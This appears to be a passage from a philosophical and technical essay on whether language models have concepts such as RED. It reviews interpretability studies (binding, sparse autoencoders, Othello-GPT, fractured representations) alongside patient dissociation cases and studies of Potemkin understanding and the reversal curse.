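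Language models can avoid mixing up which properties belong to which things because they keep separate activity for each token and pass information between tokens. In *Traces of Meaning and Binding in LLMs*, Bau (2026) describes matching things with their properties as a classic puzzle to which language models have learned a surprising solution. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt gave models short passages that, for example, matched people with the cities they lived in. They found that a model marks a person and the right city with similar patterns of activity. When they swapped these patterns between two people, the model tended to swap the cities in its answers.

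This is better evidence of combinatorial integration than the Golden Gate feature. If the same mechanism works for colours, a model could represent the lime as red by joining two separate states, even though it has probably read about far more green limes. The experiment tested only small sets of pairs present in the passage, so it does not show that the model can form every combination Evans's constraint requires.

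### Dogs under animals

If features for dogs and animals stand in the right relation, ANIMAL should be active whenever DOG is. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested for this with six kinds of sparse autoencoder and three networks that process images. One of their measures is the probability that the more general feature is active when the more specific one is:

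P(ANIMAL is active | DOG is active)

Many sensible groups emerged, but most of the hierarchies had only two levels. In the standard type of autoencoder, about a third of the features fitted into a hierarchy, and only about 80 of those 2,120 features lay at the third level or deeper. In another type, 1,147 of 3,341 features lay that deep, though the differences between the lower levels were often slight. Building a hierarchy into the autoencoder in advance did not help, because the resulting hierarchy had no clear relation to meaning.

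Part of the problem is feature absorption, which can arise from how sparse autoencoders work. To represent a scarlet coat, an autoencoder could activate both RED and SCARLET. But training penalises activity, so it may incur a smaller penalty by activating only SCARLET and building the direction for red into it. RED then does not activate for scarlet things. Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form, in which the general feature stays active but weakens as the specific one strengthens. So the model may still represent scarlet as a kind of red even if an extracted RED feature does not activate for scarlet things.

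Some of the hierarchies would also lead to false inferences. One placed roosters, hens and eggs under chickens, and chickens under birds, but an egg is not a kind of chicken. It also put angels among the birds, probably because of their wings. Another put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under "pool". That image network had learned from captions, and the word "pool" had grouped things that look quite different. Grandien and colleagues built most of these hierarchies from how often features were active together. They did not test whether the networks used the hierarchies to draw conclusions, so the results show neither inferential nor combinatorial integration. The results also don't show how well the method would work on a language model's text.

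### Different features from the same model

Another difficulty is that the features an autoencoder learns can depend on the random weights it starts training with. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, cite evidence of this from several researchers, including Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose. In one of Paulo and Belrose's experiments, autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights shared only about 30% of their features.

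Squires and Ravikumar use a small example to show why the data may not determine a single explanation. In it, half of a network's activity has pattern *u* and half has pattern *v*. This could be because there are two equally common categories, one of which always produces *u* and the other *v*. It fits the data equally well if three-quarters of the inputs belong to a category that produces *u* two-thirds of the time and *v* otherwise, and the rest belong to one that always produces *v*, since *u* again occurs half the time (¾ × ⅔ = ½). Under the first explanation, *v* always indicates the second category, while under the other it is equally likely to come from either category.

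Grandien and colleagues report that their hierarchies were similar in size and shape in three runs, but this does not show that the runs found the same features. Steering is less vulnerable to this problem. If pushing a model's activity in one direction makes it write about the Golden Gate Bridge, the effect is real even if another autoencoder would have divided the activity differently. But we have less reason to say that this direction is the model's own unit of thought.

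Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, try to define such units more strictly. They require that the units rebuild the model's activity accurately and remain distinguishable from one another. If up to *K* units are active at once, the greatest overlap between any two, μ, must satisfy:

μ < 1 / (2*K* − 1)

With three active units, for instance, the overlap must be below 0.2. They call the second property stability, but the term does not mean that separate runs find the same units. Their version of the sparse autoencoder met both requirements well for several kinds of model.

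Hu and colleagues then compared the units with an expert-made database that breaks word meanings into basic components. A few units matched a component directly, but more often the match required combining several units from different layers. If RED is like this, a researcher who looks for a single red feature may miss most of it. However, the researchers made these combinations themselves, so they do not show that the model combines RED with other concepts in the same way.

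### A board inside a language model

The best-studied example of a connected set of representations comes from a model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly generated games. Each game was a list of moves, such as "D3", with no mention of a board, colours or rules.

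The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing all games that began with just one of the four possible opening moves. This copy's top prediction was still illegal only about 0.02% of the time in games with that opening.

They next trained probes to read from the model's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Simple linear probes did badly, but more flexible ones were wrong about only 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% in an untrained model. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg later showed that linear probes also worked well if they were trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The model had to predict moves for both players in turn, so whose disc it was mattered more than its colour.

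Both groups also changed the model's activity so that a probe would classify a disc as the other player's. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the changed board, even though it had received the same list of moves. This worked even for arrangements of discs that no legal game could produce.

Othello-GPT shows combinatorial integration over a small range, since its representations of squares and their contents can combine in new arrangements. It also shows something close to inferential integration, because whether D3 is a legal move follows from the contents of several other squares, and changing one of them changes the model's predictions. But it represents only three possible contents for each square and can use these representations only to predict moves.

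In 2024 Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others found evidence that, even in this small domain, the model works out the board using many narrow rules for particular squares and patterns of moves rather than one general rule. A person who understands how discs are trapped can use the same rule anywhere on the board.

The model also seems to depend less on its representation of the board near the end of a game. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate then, though the model still predicted legal moves well. It sometimes computed the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. This is probably because few squares are still empty by then and most of them are legal moves, so the model can do well by predicting any empty square.

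## Cases in which knowledge of a category comes apart

Near the end of a game, Othello-GPT could predict legal moves without relying much on its representation of the board. In people, brain damage can separate abilities that normally go together. In 1966 the neurologists Norman Geschwind and Michael Fusillo described a man who, after a stroke, could not name the colours he saw or point to a colour when he heard its name. He could still sort and match colours, so his colour vision worked. He could also say what colour a familiar object usually is, so he still knew the words and had lost only the connection between them and the colours.

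Harnad wanted to replace concepts with category-detectors and category-names, and this man seems to have kept both. He could tell a red shirt from a green one and could say that blood is red, but neither ability helped him with the other. It would be odd to say either that he had lost the concept RED or that he had it exactly as before.

### What brain damage can separate

In 1989 Cynthia Ochipa and colleagues described a man who could name tools and point to the right one when he heard its name, but ate with a toothbrush and brushed his teeth with a comb. Other patients lose much of what they know about one kind of thing. In 1984 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice reported on four people who had survived a viral infection of the brain. One could explain what a briefcase and a compass are, but said he didn't know when asked about a parrot.

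In 1991 Argye Hillis and Alfonso Caramazza gave two patients the same items, and one did much worse with animals than with other things, while the other did much better with them. Item difficulty therefore cannot fully explain why some patients do worse with living things. Critics had suspected it could, because the test pictures of living things tended to be less familiar and more complicated.

These patients had whole concepts before their injuries, so we can ask which part they lost. With a neural network, we can't assume that the parts were ever connected. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, describes the methods used to study patients, infants and animals as a toolbox for evaluating AI, but also suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural system.

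### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for one such pattern. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, fails to produce a fitting rhyme, and then correctly answers that its words do not rhyme. They name the phenomenon after Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

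Their argument begins with why exams work for people. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write haikus that are wrong in the same way. Because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, a few questions can rule out all the misunderstandings. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if a person accepts *x* as a correct use of a concept and 0 if not, and let *c*(*x*) be the correct answer. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which the following holds for every way *f* in which people interpret the concept:

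if *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*

A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but misinterprets the concept on other questions. We would then learn little about the model from an exam designed for people.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then asked each model to use the concepts it had defined correctly. For classification, a model had to say whether something was an example of the concept. For generation, it had to produce an example that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity". For editing, it had to change something so that it became an example or stopped being one.

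| Task | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers after a correct definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classification | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The first two columns of numbers differ for classification because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for that task. A model could get half the answers right by guessing, so they doubled the rate to make 1 equivalent to guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the doubling as confusing and halves the figures for all three tasks. But the study doubled only the classification rates, so the post understates the error rates for the other two tasks.

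The post also objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed the first objection by requiring several correct classifications as well as a definition, and the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. They also give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people make them. Even the post's author doubts that people would be wrong 20 or 30% of the time.

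Some of the tasks also tested more than the concept. One asked for a table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. An economics student who understood Pareto optimality might still get this wrong without scrap paper. Rhyming tasks depend on sound, but a language model receives tokens. A person deaf from birth might define rhyme correctly and then choose words that only look as if they rhyme, much as a blind person can explain a lot about red but cannot match a shirt to trousers by color.

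The formal definition is also too strict, because it requires *f* and *c* to agree on everything. Burge's patient, who was wrong about where arthritis can occur, would not count as understanding ARTHRITIS. Perhaps nobody would count as understanding RED, since people make mistakes about unusual shades.

The study's test of coherence avoids some of these problems. The researchers asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. But a coherent model can still be inaccurate, because it can apply the wrong idea consistently, as the person with the five-eight-five haikus does. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was more coherent than DeepSeek-V3 but worse at editing.

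All seven models in the main test came out in 2024 or early 2025, so these rates describe an earlier generation of models. The gap between defining and applying a concept could be much smaller in late-2026 models, or it could now appear with harder concepts instead.

### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported a different kind of gap in *The Reversal Curse*. They found that models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains, they invented celebrities that the models could not already know about. They then trained the models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When a model was given the description and had to supply the name, it was no more likely to produce the right name than a random word.

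A model with the same limitation might learn from one sentence that gules is the heraldic term for red, and then be able to say what gules is but not what heralds call red. The models had trouble recalling the fact from their weights, but could usually infer the reverse if the original sentence was in the prompt. So although this looks like a failure of inferential integration, because anyone who understands identity can infer *b* = *a* from *a* = *b*, it is poor evidence that the models didn't understand identity. People have milder versions of the same problem, such as difficulty reciting the alphabet backwards.

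How a model is trained makes a large difference to its performance on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns to predict each word from the words before it, with GLM, which learns to fill gaps using the text on both sides. On one reversal task, GLM was right about 80% of the time, while Llama was never right. Further training with a different method then raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

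Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, explained why training on trillions of words had not solved the reversal curse. A few things are mentioned often in text but most are mentioned rarely, so a model's training text may present a rare fact in only one order. They also trained models on text in reverse order, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

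These experiments show how training could store a fact in only one direction in models from 2023 and 2024, but not whether models in 2026 still have this limitation. Everyday use of a chatbot would not show this either, because the chatbot might find the name by searching the web or listing directors until it reached the right one.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network can also be fragmented internally even when all its answers are correct. The paper hypothesises that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network uses several unconnected mechanisms for one thing, and entangled if things that should be independent interfere with each other. The ideal alternative is a unified factored representation,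 with one mechanism for each thing and no interference.

Their main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a point's coordinates, *x* and *y*, and its distance from the centre, *d* = √(*x*² + *y*²), and outputs the colour of that point. Running the network on every point produces the picture, so the picture shows everything the network can do.

One of the networks draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from a set of 15. The site then altered the networks that had drawn those pictures to make the next 15. Kumar and colleagues gave random weights to a network with an equivalent structure and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the skull, and the two skulls look identical.

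Researchers can also draw the activity of each unit inside these networks as a picture, because each unit has a value at every point. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right sides match from an early layer onwards, and different units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are a disorganised patchwork, and the two sides do not match until the output.

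Kumar and colleagues next changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. Changing some weights in the Picbreeder network widened the skull's mouth or made it wink, but it still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways and almost always broke its symmetry. The researchers chose examples that showed both networks at their best, but they also published all the others.

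Kumar and colleagues also changed many weights together in random directions, because the trained network might be well organised along directions that do not line up with single units or weights, as is often the case for features in language models. The Picbreeder skull still varied in meaningful ways, but the trained network's skull did not.

This is good evidence about these networks, but training on one picture does little to make a network learn that skulls in general are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues offer the skull as an analogy for large models, and they ask whether training on many skulls would lead a network to unify the two sides. Their evidence from large models is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave ten as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 answered correctly, but this doesn't show whether it had one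 method of adding or just covered more cases. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at chosen positions in a list but not the words at chosen positions in a sentence. That comparison used three attempts at each task, and the second task was harder because changing a word can make a sentence ungrammatical.

Later work suggests that the result depends on the details of training. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that ordinary training can find a well-organised solution to the picture task, but only for a narrow range of network depths and patterns of connection. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, who include two of Kumar's co-authors, added a second network that tries to compress the first one's internal activity. They trained the first network to reduce this total:

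loss = error on the task + λ × error in rebuilding the activity

The number λ sets how much the second error counts. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the extra term favours them. With this method, a network that draws a butterfly developed visibly more regular internal patterns. The method also helped a small network similar to a language model learn division on a 97-hour clock, typically in about a twelfth as many training steps.

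Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found organised representations without any such addition. They trained small networks of the type used in language models on sequences of artificial tokens. Each token stood for a combination of outputs from five hidden processes, as if a language had unrelated words for "red circle" and "red square". Tracking every joint state of the five processes would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately would take only 5 × 2 = 10, and the trained networks used about ten. Even when the processes were not independent, the networks began by representing them separately, although this made their predictions worse.

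Ordinary training therefore does not inevitably produce fracture, at least when the data have many examples and separable parts. But Shai and colleagues knew the parts because they had built them into the data, whereas nobody can list the parts of everything people write about red.

Suppose a language model had one mechanism for red fruit and an unconnected one for red traffic lights, and answered every question about both correctly. Someone who identifies concepts with abilities might credit it with the concept RED, but Evans would object that it does not exercise a single ability in thinking about both. Researchers could test for the difference by teaching a model a new fact about red using only examples of fruit. A model with a single representation of red should extend the fact to traffic lights, while a model with unconnected mechanisms might not.

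### Sound and shallow methods side by side

Beckmann and Queloz think language models differ from humans in using general procedures, rules of thumb and memorised answers in parallel. Kumar and colleagues mention the example of one of Anthropic's Claude models adding 36 and 59. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that one pathway estimated the total at around 92, while another calculated that the last digit must be 5. Only 95 fits both results. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, in which they carry the one. That method is also correct, but it doesn't match the calculation the researchers found.

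A rough estimate and a last digit together make a good method, though Kumar and colleagues treat the estimate as a sign of fracture. People also combine methods. A driver may recognise a red light both by its colour and by its position at the top of the signal. If she reacts slowly to an unfamiliar signal with the lights side by side, we would conclude that she had been relying on position, not that she lacked the concept RED.

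Parallel mechanisms make test results harder to interpret. A model may answer one question about red from a general representation and the next from a memorised phrase, so a single success or failure is weak evidence of whether it has the general representation.

### What a failure shows

In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, from performance, her use of it. Tiredness or limited memory can make someone say an ungrammatical sentence in a language she knows perfectly. The same distinction applies to concepts. Someone in a hurry may say "green" when she means "red", which is an error of performance.

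A model might define "red" correctly but often misjudge whether curtains are red from descriptions of their colour. It may have memorised a definition without having the concept, have a partial grasp of the concept, or have the concept but use it badly. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by repeating the test with many wordings and then removing obstacles, for example by shortening the prompt or letting the model reason before it answers.

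| Reading | Pattern of errors | Effect of removing obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The concept is missing | Close to guessing on unfamiliar cases | Little |
| The grasp is partial | The same kinds of case go wrong each time, such as dark reds | Little, unless someone corrects the model |
| The concept is present but badly used | Errors vary between attempts or follow a particular obstacle | Most errors disappear |

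Warrington and Shallice proposed a similar rule for patients. A patient who fails on the same items every time has probably lost the knowledge, while one who fails on different items each time probably has trouble retrieving it. Other researchers have questioned how well the rule works. Consistent failure is ambiguous in models too, because an obstacle to retrieval could block the same items every time.

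The reversal curse fits the third reading best, since putting the fact in the prompt usually removed the problem. In the Potemkin study, GPT-4o's contradictory answers suggest that it sometimes used a concept badly, but the error rates alone cannot distinguish bad use from partial grasp. The study gives little support to the idea that the concepts were missing altogether, because the classification score of 0.55 is well below the 1 that guessing would give.

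Researchers should attribute a failure to performance only if they can identify an obstacle and show that removing it helps. They also have to make sure that the help does not supply the missing knowledge, as a prompt would if it listed which shades count as red. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained system from an embedded system, which also includes resources such as tools or a person's instructions. If a model classifies colours correctly only when someone guides it through each step, the evidence supports a claim about the model together with its guide.

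Researchers can also examine a model's internal states, which is hard to do with a patient. If switching off the internal state a model uses to define "red" also makes it worse at classifying red things, the model was probably using one representation for both tasks, and its earlier mistakes came from how it used that representation. If only the definition gets worse, the model may be more like Geschwind and Fusillo's patient, except that its two abilities may never have been connected.
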